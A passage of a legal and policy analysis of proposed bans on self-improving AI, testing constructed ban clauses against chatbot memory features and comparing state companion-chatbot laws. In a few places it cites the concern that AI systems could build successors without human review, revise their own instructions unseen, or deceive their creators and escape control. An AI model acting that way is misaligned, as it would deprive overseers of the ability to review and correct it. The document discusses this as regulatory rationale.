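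Sobel's bill would create criminal offenses punishable by fines or imprisonment, but it is unlikely to become law. It is a private member's bill, and such bills rarely pass without government support. Figueiredo (2026) reported on September 8, in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, that the British government will not back the bill, although it is "exploring" narrower measures on national security risks.

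The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, wants a treaty instead. It expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a draft treaty that would postpone superintelligence until proper safeguards exist, which could take decades. MIRI describes superintelligence as AI "smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". A system that beat people at most but not all tasks would not meet that description, but it would probably meet Sanders and Casar's.

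### A bill that would monitor AI research

In August 2026, two members of the House, Democrat George Whitesides of California and Republican Pat Harrigan of North Carolina, instead wanted the government to find out how much AI research is already automated. Whitesides said that Washington was "flying blind" on how fast people are handing this work to AI.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026) uses the term "self-improving" only in its title. It concerns the ability of AI systems to "autonomously facilitate or conduct research on or development of" AI. This wording includes a model that designs a different model, which a definition that refers to AI improving "itself" could miss. It also excludes changes unrelated to AI research.

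AI companies can sign agreements under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that sets technical standards, tests their new models before release. Under the bill, NIST's director could sign such an agreement only if it included tests of whether the model can carry out AI research by itself and a promise by the company to answer questions about how much AI had contributed to building the model.

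The director could ask for any figures the company already keeps on this, and for an estimate of how much of the work AI did "without human review". The company would also have to explain how it made the estimate. The answer has no legal consequence, so although this resembles an approval condition, a company could report that nobody had reviewed any of the work and still release the model.

The bill restricts only the director, who could no longer sign agreements without these terms. A company that never signed an agreement wouldn't have to disclose anything. A more demanding bill could make disclosure compulsory, but a voluntary system might still give lawmakers better information than they have now. They would need that information to write a good ban, since they can't set a sensible limit on AI's share of the research without knowing the current share.

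The table sorts the main texts by the parts of a ban clause.

| Text | What it forbids | Part changed | What would make it legal | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS (2024) | Being able to copy or improve itself, or to create AI of similar or greater ability | "Itself", not defined | Explicit human approval and assistance | Not specified |
| ControlAI, White House response (2025) | AI improving or developing other AI; autonomous self-improvement | Other AI systems, or the system itself | No exception for AI improving other AI | Left to the regulator |
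| New York State Assembly, Part B (2025) | Releasing a modified or upgraded system without consent | Source code | Written consent, or silence for at least thirty business days | The licensed company |
| New York State Assembly, Part D (2025) | Five harmful uses of AI | None | State authorization after a public hearing | Anyone at the operator who knowingly runs the system |
| Sanders and Casar (2026) | Developing or deploying superintelligence | None | Nothing in the summary | Companies and individuals |
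| U.S. House of Representatives, monitoring bill (2026) | Nothing that a company does | None | Not applicable | Nobody |

### Six test clauses

The real proposals differ in so many ways that it is hard to see which words matter. The six short clauses below differ in only a few parts, so applying each one to the same memory features is a simpler way to compare wording. They are constructed examples and do not quote any bill.

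| Clause | Constructed wording | Part changed | Effect required | Approval condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No AI system may modify itself. | "Itself" | None | None |
| B | No AI system may improve itself without explicit human approval. | "Itself" | Improvement | Explicit human approval |
| C | No AI system may alter its own weights or source code. | Weights or source code | None | None |
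| D | No AI system may continue to learn after deployment. | Not specified | Learning | None |
| E | No one may use AI to conduct AI research and development. | None | None | None |
| F | No AI system may exceed a stated capability. | None | Capability above the limit | None |

We assume that all six bans apply to any AI system a company offers to the public, and that the company is liable for a breach, so any difference in the results comes from the wording of the ban.

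Clause A is the bluntest version of the idea. Clause B is closer to IDAIS but leaves out the wording on copying, successors and assistance. It also resembles Khanna's planned ban, which would last until federal safeguards exist. The exception in Khanna's ban would depend on Congress or a regulator acting, not on a person approving a particular change.

Clause C uses the term "source code" from the New York bill and adds the model's weights, which the bill leaves out. Unlike the New York rule, it restricts only changes the system makes to itself, so the company's engineers could still retrain the model. It is the most precise of the six, but it would not stop a model from designing a successor.

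The word "learn" makes clause D ambiguous. AI researchers often use it to mean training, which changes a model's weights, but in everyday speech it also covers hearing a fact and remembering it. The New York bill's description of software that can "learn from and adapt to new data" could have either meaning. The drafter would also have to decide when deployment begins, because companies usually test a new model on some users before they release it to everyone.

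Clause E follows ControlAI's rule against AIs improving AIs, but it forbids people from using AIs for this purpose rather than forbidding the AIs from doing it. It has no threshold like the "major role" in *A Narrow Path*, so a researcher who asks a chatbot to explain an error message in a training program might be breaking the law. It also makes no exception for safety research, even though that research is partly about keeping such systems under control.

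Clause F follows Sanders and Casar, the British bill and MIRI. What it covers depends on what the limit is and how a regulator measures it. In the AppWorld experiment, an agent scored higher with saved notes than without them, so the drafter would have to specify whether the limit applies to the model alone or to the whole assistant, including its memory store.

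## Which memory features each ban wording would catch

None of the six test clauses mentions memory, so whether one of them covers a memory feature depends on how a court reads words such as "system", "itself" and "learn". Five features represent the main designs in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini:

- a fact saved on request, as when a user says "remember that I'm vegetarian"
- background synthesis, the automatic rewriting of the memory store that OpenAI calls dreaming
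- topic files shared with an agent, as with Claude and Cowork
- chat search, which looks up old conversations and writes nothing new
- personalization from connected apps, such as Gemini's use of Gmail and Google Photos.

A reading of a clause that would ban custom instructions or music recommenders is probably too broad. Custom instructions can contain the same words as a saved memory, but the user writes them. A music recommender adapts to each listener automatically, and hardly anyone considers it dangerous.

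Some recommenders change more deeply than a chatbot with memory does. In one common design, the software gives every listener and every song a short list of numbers. It predicts how much someone will like a song by multiplying the two lists pair by pair and adding up the results. Suppose a listener's numbers are p = (0.5, 0.5) and a heavy metal song's are q = (1, 0), so the prediction is 0.5. She skips the song, which the software counts as 0, so the prediction was off by −0.5. The software then corrects her numbers by a small step, here 0.2 times the error:

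p' = p + 0.2 × (−0.5) × q = (0.4, 0.5)

With her new numbers, the song scores 0.4 and is less likely to play again. The software can correct the song's numbers in the same way, which slightly changes what other people hear. Developers set a language model's weights with similar small corrections, but they finish before the model starts answering users. The recommender in the table below keeps making corrections while people use it, without an engineer starting each one.

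| Feature | A: modify itself | B: improve itself without explicit human approval | C: alter its own weights or source code | D: continue to learn after deployment | E: use AI for AI research | F: exceed a capability limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact saved on request | Arguable | Not caught | Not caught | Arguable | Not caught | Not caught |
| Background synthesis | Arguable | Arguable | Not caught | Arguable | Not caught | Not caught |
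| Topic files shared with an agent | Arguable | Arguable | Not caught | Arguable | Not caught | Arguable |
| Chat search | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught |
| Connected apps | Arguable | Arguable | Not caught | Arguable | Not caught | Not caught |
| *Comparison:* custom instructions | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught | Arguable | Not caught | Not caught |
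| *Comparison:* music recommender | Caught | Arguable | Arguable | Caught | Not caught | Not caught |

"Arguable" means a competent lawyer could make a serious case for either side. No clause clearly catches any of the five memory features, and the only two cells marked "caught" are for the music recommender.

Clause C, the most precise of the six, is the easiest to apply to memory. It would not catch ChatGPT's memory, because saving a note changes neither the weights nor the source code. If OpenAI later trains a model on chats and memories, the company, not the assistant, alters the weights. The clause is harder to apply to the music recommender. It might catch the app, because the software learned the listener's numbers from data, much as training sets a model's weights, but an engineer might call those numbers a profile.

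Clause E doesn't depend on memory. A researcher who asks Claude to debug a training program uses AI for AI research whether or not Claude remembers her project.

Clause F could matter for topic files because notes about how to do a task, unlike notes about a person, can raise an agent's general ability. If a regulator tests an agent with an empty memory store and finds it just under the limit, the agent could exceed the limit months later without any change to the model. That would break the rule if the limit covers the agent's notes as well as the model.

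### Whether the "system" includes the memory store

Clause A would catch a saved memory only if the memory store is part of the "AI system". The test clauses apply to what a company offers the public, which is the whole assistant, not just its weights. New York's A3356 also defines an advanced AI system as a product, a "digital application or software" that autonomously does things that traditionally require human intelligence.

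*How to Count AIs*, an article about legal responsibility for AI agents, points out that a "single" agent is often "an ensemble of instances based on multiple models". If a ban treated each of those models as a separate system, a company could avoid it by having one model rewrite another, because neither would have modified itself.

Still, an application doesn't necessarily include what its customers put into it; a letter, for example, isn't part of the word processor someone used to write it. Assistants also work without saved memories, as in an unpersonalized temporary chat, and users can copy their memories to a competitor's product.

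The comparison with a letter is imperfect, though, because people write letters for other people to read, while a memory store exists mainly for the assistant to use. The store also changes the assistant's answers, whereas a word processor works the same way whatever the letters contain. The broader reading therefore seems slightly better, but a judge could reasonably disagree.

A drafter could also use the term "found systems" from *A Narrow Path* in clause A. The clause would then cover a model's weights but probably not a memory store, because the model writes the store in ordinary sentences and no optimization process produces it.

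Connected apps are a weaker case for clause A than background synthesis, because a user's mailbox is clearly not part of Gemini. But information can move from the mailbox into Gemini. Google tells users who want Gemini to forget something from a connected app to disconnect the app and also delete every chat that contains the information, since Gemini may otherwise still find it there. If Gemini also stores conclusions it draws from emails, those are at least as much a part of the assistant as a saved memory.

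### Whether the assistant changes "itself"

When Claude or ChatGPT saves a memory during a chat, the model writes the text and the company's software stores it. A company might argue that the model therefore hasn't modified anything.

That argument doesn't help the company much. If the system is the whole assistant, it includes the software as well as the model, so the assistant has written to its own store. If the system is only the model, the store is outside it, and the company wins regardless of who saved the text. Who saved it would matter only if the law counted the store as part of the system but not the software that writes to it, and it is hard to see why anyone would define a system that way.

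It matters more who decides what the store will contain. With custom instructions, the user chooses both the fact and the wording, so she has modified the assistant. When she asks ChatGPT to remember that she is vegetarian, she chooses the fact, and ChatGPT at most chooses the wording. Most people would probably say she made that change too, with the assistant's help.

With background synthesis, the model selects the facts, words them and later revises them. OpenAI describes the memory as ChatGPT's own, saying that dreaming lets ChatGPT "revise its memory" after a trip ends. Topic files are similar, since Anthropic says that Claude "saves on its own" as well as on request. If the store is part of the system, clause A probably catches both features.

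The music recommender is a clearer case of self-modification. A listener's numbers resemble a memory about her, but the songs' numbers belong to no particular customer and affect everyone. The software also corrects both sets of numbers itself, so it modifies itself on almost any reading.

### Whether a better-fitting answer is an "improvement"

Clause B applies only if the change improves the system. Companies can't easily deny that memory is an improvement, because they advertise it as one. OpenAI calls memory "central to making ChatGPT more useful". Anthropic writes that memory turns Claude "from a stateless chat interface into a knowledgeable collaborator".

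A company could reply that the service improved but the system's abilities did not, just as a waiter who learns that a regular customer is vegetarian serves her better without becoming more skilled. Some background synthesis is also closer to upkeep than improvement. For example, changing "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore" keeps a record accurate.

The IDAIS statement, which contains clause B, supports the company's side. Right after its ban on AI that can copy or improve itself, it refers to new systems of "similar or greater abilities". That suggests the ban is about what a system can do in general, not how well it suits one person.

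On this narrower reading, clause B doesn't cover memories about a user's diet or her manager's taste in reports, whether they come from chats or connected apps. It could still cover an agent's notes if they record a better way of doing a job. Topic files can hold both kinds of information, so they are the most likely of the five features to be covered.

Music recommenders raise the same question. Their developers measure success by whether people listen to the suggestions, and by that measure a recommender improves itself every day, though only at this task. If serving one customer better counts as improvement, clause B could cover a lot of ordinary software, which is a good reason to prefer the narrower reading.

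### Whether learning requires a change in weights

Clause D doesn't mention improvement or specify who makes the change, so what it covers depends on what "learn" means. An AI engineer defending a company would say that a model learns during training, when its weights change. The word "continue" supports this reading, because it suggests that the clause forbids more of the learning that happened before deployment, which was training.

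The companies, however, use "learn" in its everyday sense, which includes remembering a fact. OpenAI writes that dreaming "allows ChatGPT to learn from many conversations", and that memory helps ChatGPT learn a user's preferences. Even researchers sometimes use the word when a model's weights stay fixed, as in "in-context learning", the ability to pick up a task from examples in the model's context.

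But the everyday meaning can cover almost anything. If a user says in one message that she is vegetarian and asks for recipes in the next, she has taught the assistant something in this sense. Clause D would then ban ordinary conversation, which can't be what a drafter meant.

A judge could choose an intermediate reading, in which an assistant learns a fact if it still has the fact after the conversation ends. Saved facts, background synthesis and topic files would count as learning. Connected apps would count to the extent that Gemini keeps what it finds. Chat search probably wouldn't count, because the assistant only keeps a transcript and draws nothing from it until the user asks, but this is the least certain of the cells marked "not caught".

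This compromise also covers custom instructions, which few people would want to ban. An assistant that reads "I am vegetarian" in a settings box has that fact in every later conversation, just as if it had saved the line itself. This comparison favors the engineer's definition. The music recommender learns even by her definition, because it corrects its numbers much as training does, so clause D catches it.

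### What counts as explicit human approval

Even if background synthesis improves the assistant, clause B allows it with "explicit human approval". A company could cite a user's request, an enabled memory setting, or its own decision to release the feature as that approval.

A user's request is the strongest form of approval. Someone who types "remember that I'm vegetarian" approves the change before it happens and names the particular fact, though she usually doesn't see the exact wording first. Clause B requires a human's approval and doesn't say which human, so her request should be enough. The table therefore marks the saved fact "not caught" even if it improves the assistant. However, only about 4% to 5% of the ChatGPT memories in the two studies of donated data came from user requests.

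A setting that is on by default is much weaker evidence of explicit approval. Claude's memory is on for free and individual paid accounts unless the user turns it off. Someone who has never opened the settings may be happy with memory but hasn't explicitly approved it. Lawmakers can decide that silence counts as approval, as the New York bill does when the secretary of state fails to answer a licensed company in time. Without a rule like that, "explicit" seems to exclude silence.

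When she signed up, she clicked a button to accept the company's terms of service, which cover the whole product. The company might call that explicit approval of every later change to the memory store, but it could then equally count as approval of a new model or anything else the terms mention.

A company has a better argument when the setting is off by default. Google invites eligible users to opt in to Personal Intelligence and choose which available apps to connect, if any. When it launched the feature, it disconnected Google Workspace and Google Photos for people who had already linked them to Gemini, so they had to choose again. That looks like explicit approval of access to those apps. But once a user has opted in, personalization is on by default in every new chat, and she doesn't approve each conclusion Gemini draws. Google says these can include insights about her relationships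 and the people in her life. She could reasonably say that agreeing to let Gemini find her hotel booking didn't include letting it work out who her friends are.

Claude's setting for sensitive topics comes closer to approval of individual changes, because the user gets a notice for each one. But the notice comes after Claude has saved the memory, so she can only object to it and delete it rather than approve it beforehand.

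People at OpenAI decided that ChatGPT would rewrite its memories in the background and designed the process, and there is probably a record of the decision to release it. If that decision counted as approval of every later rewrite, clause B would forbid almost nothing. A laboratory director could sign one form that lets an automated research system design and train its own successors for six months, and every successor would have "explicit human approval" even though no person had looked at any of them. Such a ban is mainly meant to prevent this, so approval of a process can't always cover everything the process later does.

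Requiring approval for every change would be too strict. ChatGPT would have to ask before correcting the tense of a sentence about Singapore, and people would soon approve the requests without reading them.

One sensible compromise would let a single approval cover a kind of change if the approver could understand its limits in advance. Background synthesis might meet that test, because it changes text about one user and the approver can know that it will never touch the weights. Six months of automated AI research would fail, because nobody could know beforehand what the final system would be able to do. Clause B doesn't state this test, so a judge would have to infer it from the word "approval".

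| What the company relies on | Is it explicit? | Does it cover the particular change? | Would it satisfy clause B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User asks the assistant to remember a fact | Yes | Yes, apart from the exact wording | Probably |
| User turns on a setting or connects an app | Yes | Only the kind of change | Arguable |
| User leaves a default setting on | No | No | Probably not |
| User sees a notice after the save | No, she only fails to object | Yes, but too late | Probably not |
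| Company decides to release the feature | Yes | Only the process | Only if one approval can cover all later changes |

It is also unclear whose approval such a clause would require. A ban on self-improving AI exists to protect the public, and a person who wants vegetarian recipes cannot judge whether a system is becoming dangerous. IDAIS requires human "assistance" as well as approval, and the people who help to build an AI system are normally engineers, not customers. The World Economic Forum (2025), which cites the IDAIS statement, gives "unauthorized self-replication" as an example of an AI red line. The word "unauthorized" also suggests approval by a developer or an official, because a person needs authority to authorize something.

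Clause B is therefore hard to apply to memory features. The approval they collect comes from users and mostly concerns privacy, whereas the clause is probably about safety. This mismatch matters little for a fact saved on request, because the company approved the feature and the user approved the entry. It matters most for background synthesis, where the company has approved only the process and the user may have approved nothing.

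### The argument that memory is a customer file

Suppose a hotel writes on a guest's record that she wants a quiet room. On her next visit, the desk clerk reads the note and gives her a room at the back. The hotel serves her differently because it updated her customer file, as businesses routinely do, but most people wouldn't say the hotel had modified itself.

The strongest defense of memory features is that they record facts about customers, such as "the user is vegetarian." That note affects only the customer's conversations, and she can delete it or take it to another company. It does nothing until software gives it to a model. If the company misuses it, privacy law already offers remedies, such as the GDPR right to see what data a company holds.

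Custom instructions strengthen this defense. A user can type "I am vegetarian" in the settings, or the assistant can save the same sentence from a chat. If both reach the model in the same way, then W, P, q and the text that memory adds are identical in the two cases, and the assistant should behave the same way. It would therefore be strange to treat the saved memory as dangerous self-modification but the typed instruction as a setting.

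The comparison with the music recommender is less helpful to the companies. A listener's numbers are a kind of customer file, since they record her taste and affect what she hears. But the recommender also adjusts the songs' numbers, which aren't about her and change what other people hear. The customer-file argument therefore protects only part of the recommender. For the same reason, it would stop protecting chatbot memory if a company began sharing useful notes among all its users.

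### The argument that memory is self-written instructions

In a hotel, one employee usually writes the note and another decides what to do about it. The opposing argument is that chatbot memory removes people from this process, because the model decides what to record, writes it down, and later reads it and acts on it. A closer comparison would be a hotel clerk who wrote his own job manual, followed it, and revised it every night without showing the manager.

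Some of the memory store's contents are much more like a manual than a customer record. OpenAI's examples of preferences include "don't bring up Stan again", an instruction about how ChatGPT should behave. Users can also tell ChatGPT through the memory summary which topics to bring up and when. In an example from Anthropic, Cowork drafts an update for a user's manager and already has the manager's preferences for how updates are written.

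This argument also has a technical basis, because the company's instructions and the recalled memories both reach the model as text. Software can label which is which, and developers can train the model to treat them differently. But the basic design doesn't prevent a stored memory from working as an instruction, so writing a memory can have much the same effect as rewriting the company's instructions.

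This argument works well for custom instructions, because a person writes them and the system is therefore not modifying itself. The same words could have the same effect if the system wrote them, but the two cases would differ legally because a ban on self-modification concerns who controls the change.

This argument also covers the music recommender, which is a problem if the aim is a workable law. The recommender chooses a song, records whether the listener skips it, adjusts its own numbers and chooses again, with no person involved. By this argument, it modifies itself even more clearly than ChatGPT does. A supporter of the ban could accept that and say recommenders need control too. Or she could say an agent is more dangerous because it can draft documents and carry out tasks, while a recommender can only choose a song. That is a good reason to treat them differently, but the words "modify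 itself" don't make that distinction.

Both arguments seem right about some memories. "The user is vegetarian" belongs in a customer file, while "Check every page of results before counting orders" is an instruction that an agent has written for itself. But many memories are both. "The user prefers short answers" is a fact about a person and also an instruction to the assistant about how to write. A law that allowed one kind and banned the other would require somebody to sort millions of such sentences.

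### How a court or regulator might narrow a broad ban

A court doesn't have to give every word its widest possible meaning. Judges normally start with the ordinary meaning, then look at the surrounding text and the law's purpose. In *Yates v. United States* (2015), for example, a fisherman had undersized grouper thrown overboard and was convicted of destroying evidence under a law that covered any "record, document, or tangible object". The US Supreme Court held, five to four, that the law meant objects used to record or preserve information. A fish is a tangible object in ordinary English, but the neighboring words supported a narrower meaning, as did the fact that the law was a response to financial fraud.

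A lawyer could make a similar argument about a ban based on the IDAIS statement. Its sentence on self-improvement appears under the heading "Autonomous Replication or Improvement", and the other red lines concern power seeking, weapons of mass destruction, serious cyberattacks and deception. A note about someone's diet doesn't seem to belong on that list. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account of the Beijing meeting published by FAR.AI, describes the target as systems that can "autonomously replicate, improve, seek power or deceive their creators". This wording also suggests systems that escape human control.

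Clause B has lost most of this context. It is one sentence with no heading, no neighboring red lines and no reference to new AI systems. Judges might look at the public debate instead. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, for instance, presents the danger as models "building their own successors", which is very different from personalization. But some judges give little weight to evidence outside the law, so a drafter who wants a narrow ban shouldn't rely on the public debate to limit the clause.

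If a ban carried criminal penalties, unclear wording would help the companies, because American courts resolve serious doubt about a criminal law in the defendant's favor. Courts usually apply this principle, the rule of lenity, only after other methods have failed to settle the law's meaning.

How far a court could narrow a ban also depends on the clause. A court could read "itself" in clause A as the weights and code, or limit "learn" in clause D to training, because the words already have those meanings. It would find it much harder to read clause A as "No AI system may modify itself in a dangerous way", because that adds a condition the legislature left out.

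Before any case reached court, a regulator might announce that it doesn't consider memory stores part of an AI system. Companies can't be as sure as they once were that they could rely on such an announcement. The Institute for Law & AI's *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* describes a dispute over a law that let the US Department of Energy set efficiency standards for "small electric motors". The department applied its standards to motors of up to 3 horsepower. A manufacturers' association argued that motors above 1 horsepower were too powerful to be "small". The court found the phrase ambiguous and the department's interpretation reasonable.

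At the time, that was enough for the department to win. Under the Chevron doctrine, federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law that it administered. The Supreme Court ended this practice in 2024, and judges must now decide for themselves which reading is best. They may still find an agency's view persuasive, and Congress can expressly give an agency the power to define a term. But if a federal regulator merely announced that "itself" excluded memory, a judge could disagree. A judge could also reject an announcement that the word included memory, which protects companies.

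State law has its own rules on deference. The New York bill would let the department of state issue declaratory rulings, guidance and industry advisories, so a company could at least ask for an official answer. A legislature can also write instructions for interpretation into the law itself. Under this bill, the category of systems that threaten state or national security "shall not be liberally construed" to include anything that could hurt someone if used improperly.

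### Why a company might withdraw a feature anyway

A company could be fairly sure that it would win in court and still turn memory off. Let p be the chance that a court decides the feature is illegal, L the company's loss if that happens, and V what the feature is worth until the law becomes clear. If the company cares only about the average result, it should withdraw the feature when

p × L > V

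If a company's lawyers put the chance of losing in court at 5% and the loss would be $1 billion, the expected loss is $50 million. The company should therefore drop a feature worth $40 million, even though it would probably have won. If the law includes a prison sentence, the managers who make the decision may be much more cautious than this calculation suggests, because they bear the personal risk while the company gets the benefit of the feature.

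A favorable ruling could also come too late. Under the New York bill, if the secretary of state thinks an unregistered system may be high-risk, she can issue a binding order for its creators to stop development and public access while she reviews it. She can also suspend a license for up to thirty days without a hearing if there is a substantial risk of public harm. Those powers come from the bill's licensing rules, but a regulator enforcing a ban on self-modification might well have similar ones. A company might turn off one feature rather than risk losing public access to the whole product.

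Memory is easy to turn off because assistants work without it, and companies already limit it where rules are strict, even without a ban. Anthropic doesn't offer it to organizations with public-sector agreements or contracts covering American patient data, and OpenAI leaves its new memory system off by default in regulated workspaces.

OpenAI considers memory central to its product, so it would have a strong reason to fight the case or redesign the feature. It could stop background synthesis and keep only what users explicitly ask it to save, which would put it in a much better position under clause B. Some ChatGPT users can already go back to the older list of saved memories, so much of the software for this exists. A small company with one product and no legal department would be more likely to remove memory.

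## Chatbot laws that already use memory to define what they cover

Several American states now regulate AI companions, which are chatbots that act as a friend, partner or confidant. Some of these laws treat memory as one of the defining features of a companion, not because lawmakers feared self-improvement, but because a chatbot that can't remember its user makes a less convincing companion.

*Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) reports that eleven states had passed chatbot laws as of June 2026. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) puts the total at twelve but names the same eleven, and adds that Arizona's governor vetoed a similar bill. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) found that definitions of "chatbot" vary widely from bill to bill. Only some of the definitions mention memory.

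### New York's three conditions

New York's law took effect on November 5, 2025. New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025) defines an AI companion as a system designed to simulate "a sustained human or human-like relationship" with a user by doing three things:

- "retaining information on prior interactions or user sessions", and on the user's preferences, in order "to personalize the interaction" and encourage further use
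- asking emotional questions that the user did not prompt and that go beyond a direct response
- keeping up an ongoing dialogue about personal matters.

The words about retaining information describe the memory features of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini almost exactly. But the law joins the three items with "and", so memory alone doesn't make an assistant a companion.

Suppose the vegetarian user's assistant also remembers that she is going through a divorce. When she asks for quick dinners, the assistant gives her recipes and then asks how she has been coping since her husband moved out. If she answers, and they return to the subject every few days, a lawyer could argue that the assistant does all three things. The company could reply that it didn't design the product to simulate a human relationship. That reply is fairly strong for a general assistant, but weaker if the company trained the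 model to behave like a concerned friend.

The law also excludes systems that a business uses solely for customer service, internal purposes or employee productivity. Another exclusion covers any system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency improvements, research or technical assistance. Claude might qualify, since Anthropic advertises it as a collaborator at work. ChatGPT is a harder case because OpenAI also promotes it for planning vacations and choosing restaurants, and people also ask it about personal matters such as breakups.

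The law firm Manatt calls the definition broad in *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. Even so, it probably doesn't cover an ordinary assistant with memory. A dispute would mostly be about whether the assistant asks emotional questions and how it is marketed, since it clearly retains information.

How many products a definition covers depends heavily on its conditions besides memory. Another New York bill, New York State Senate's *A. 6767*, would cover systems that simulate "social human interaction" by retaining information about the user, asking questions, giving advice and holding simulated conversations about personal well-being. It lists four activities instead of three, but its definition is much broader because every general assistant asks questions and gives advice. A conversation with ChatGPT about how to sleep better could involve all four within a few minutes.

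### How Oregon narrowed its definition

Memory alone could have brought software under the first draft of the Oregon Legislature's *Relating to artificial intelligence companions*. The draft covered software whose outputs could do "one or more" of the things on a list, including using a record of earlier interactions to make dialogues with the user seem continuous. An assistant that remembered a user's diet might have met that condition even if it never discussed the user's feelings.

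The final law, Oregon Legislature's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026), covers only systems that meet all of its conditions. Three are nearly the same as New York's, including the one about retaining information. The law also requires that the system be designed to simulate a relationship or companionship. Oregon enacted it on March 31, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Suppose that, of 100 chatbots, 60 remember their users, 30 hold ongoing personal conversations and 10 ask unsolicited emotional questions. A definition that requires at least one of these features covers at least 60 chatbots, and all 100 if no chatbot has more than one feature. A definition that requires all three covers at most 10.

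A law that covers only chatbots with every listed feature is also easier to avoid. A company could take its chatbot outside the law by removing whichever feature its customers would miss least. For example, a chatbot could remember its user and regularly express love for them, but the law wouldn't cover it if it never asked an unsolicited emotional question. This kind of definition therefore works best when the product lawmakers are worried about needs every listed feature.

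Oregon's list of excluded purposes is longer than New York's and includes education, productivity, information analysis and technical assistance. But Oregon excludes software only if it operates "solely" for such purposes, while New York excludes tools whose primary purpose is efficiency or research. An assistant that people use mainly for work but sometimes for companionship could therefore qualify for New York's exclusion but not Oregon's.

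Products with a much narrower purpose could have the same problem. JD Supra's *Oregon SB 1546*, a lawyers' commentary, argues that the law could reach a healthcare system's patient chatbot, a university's tutoring companion or a retailer's support portal that follows up on recent purchases. Oregon's list of exclusions includes all three purposes, so this reading may be too broad. But if the patient chatbot also keeps lonely patients company, its operator would have trouble showing that the chatbot operates solely for patient care. MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation* also calls it uncertain whether the Oregon and Washington laws cover customer-service systems that retain user information and personalize their responses.

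### Relationships "across multiple interactions"

California's SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, covers AI systems that give "adaptive, human-like responses" and can meet a user's social needs, including by being able to "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". It doesn't mention stored information. In *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, Gluck (2026) compares it with Washington's HB 2225, which takes effect on January 1, 2027 and uses similar wording but leaves out social needs.

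Memory still matters under both laws, because a chatbot that remembers nothing from earlier conversations can hardly sustain a relationship with its user. A company could argue that an assistant without memory isn't a companion, but that argument is much weaker once the company turns memory on. Even without memory, the argument might fail if a court decided that each message in one very long conversation was a separate interaction.

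Memory alone is not enough in either state, since the responses must also be human-like. But a modern assistant may well meet the other conditions already, so memory could decide whether the law covers it. The same can happen with any condition in a law that requires all its conditions to be met.

Several lawyers and policy analysts think these two laws could cover general assistants. Gluck says the definitions may capture multipurpose tools such as tutors and assistants, even if companionship isn't their primary function. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes California's definition as slightly broader than New York's because it doesn't mention unsolicited prompts or retaining a user's history. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims points out in *California companion chatbot bill* that a chatbot can count as a companion whatever its purpose, unless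 an exemption applies. VonCannon, Ferraro and Canter also call California's definition broad in *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities*.

Memory can also affect what these laws exclude. California and Washington both exclude stand-alone voice assistants such as smart speakers, but only if the device neither sustains a relationship across interactions nor produces outputs likely to elicit an emotional response. Oregon excludes such devices without that condition. If a company added memory to its smart speaker's assistant, the speaker would still be excluded in Oregon but might not be in California.

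Washington puts a similar condition on customer-service bots. IAPP's *A view from DC as chatbots go mainstream new laws proliferate* warns that a company using a chatbot to build brand loyalty "may easily stray" into the law's definition of a companion.

### Definitions in which memory plays no part

The Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026) covers a broader category, AI systems that are open to the general public and primarily simulate human conversation through adaptive text, images or sound. The governor signed the act on May 29, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. ChatGPT probably qualifies, although OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT primarily answers questions and does work. Turning off ChatGPT's memory would not change whether the act covers it.

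The House's April version of Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1263* (2026) would require companies to let minors decide whether a chatbot retains information from earlier sessions to personalize later ones. Minors would have a separate choice about the use of their data for training. The official summary of the final act refers more generally to tools for managing "privacy and account settings". A rule like the one in the April text gives users control over memory without deciding whether memory makes a chatbot a companion.

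The April text also had eleven exclusions, including one for products primarily designed and marketed to businesses for uses such as productivity. The business version of an assistant could therefore be exempt while the consumer version was not, even if both used the same model and memory system. A Senate committee later added an exclusion for certain features inside other software (Colorado General Assembly, *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment*). These exclusions could become important, as two lawyers suggest in the title of their article, *Colorado's New Chatbot Law May Be Defined By Its Carveouts* (Fox and Shah, 2026).

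In Congress, the GUARD Act would bar anyone under 18 from using AI companions. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 22–0 on April 30, 2026, but no floor vote was scheduled at the time, according to Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026). Neither the bill's original definition of "AI companion" nor the committee's replacement mentions stored information about users.

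The new definition in the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026) covers chatbots that simulate "a sustained interpersonal relationship or emotional interaction" in either of two ways. The first is by showing persistent affection or taking part in conversations where the user makes emotional disclosures. The second is by having a persistent persona and presenting themselves as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity. "Persistent" describes the chatbot's affection or persona, not what it stores about the user.

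This definition could cover a general assistant even with its memory off. If a teenager tells ChatGPT about a painful breakup and it responds like a sympathetic friend, that could count as an emotional interaction involving an emotional disclosure, even if the teenager never uses it again. A company could argue that sympathy in one conversation doesn't simulate anything. EFF, a digital rights group, considers the new definition narrower than the old one but unclear in borderline cases.

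The table compares the definitions. Its last column assumes a general assistant with memory turned on.

| Law or bill | Status | Does the definition mention memory? | Is memory alone enough? | Is a general assistant covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Section 1700 | In force since November 2025 | Yes, with two other conditions | No | Probably not |
| New York, A. 6767 | Bill | Yes, with three other activities | No | Probably |
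| Oregon, first draft | Replaced | Yes, in a list where one item is enough | Possibly | Probably |
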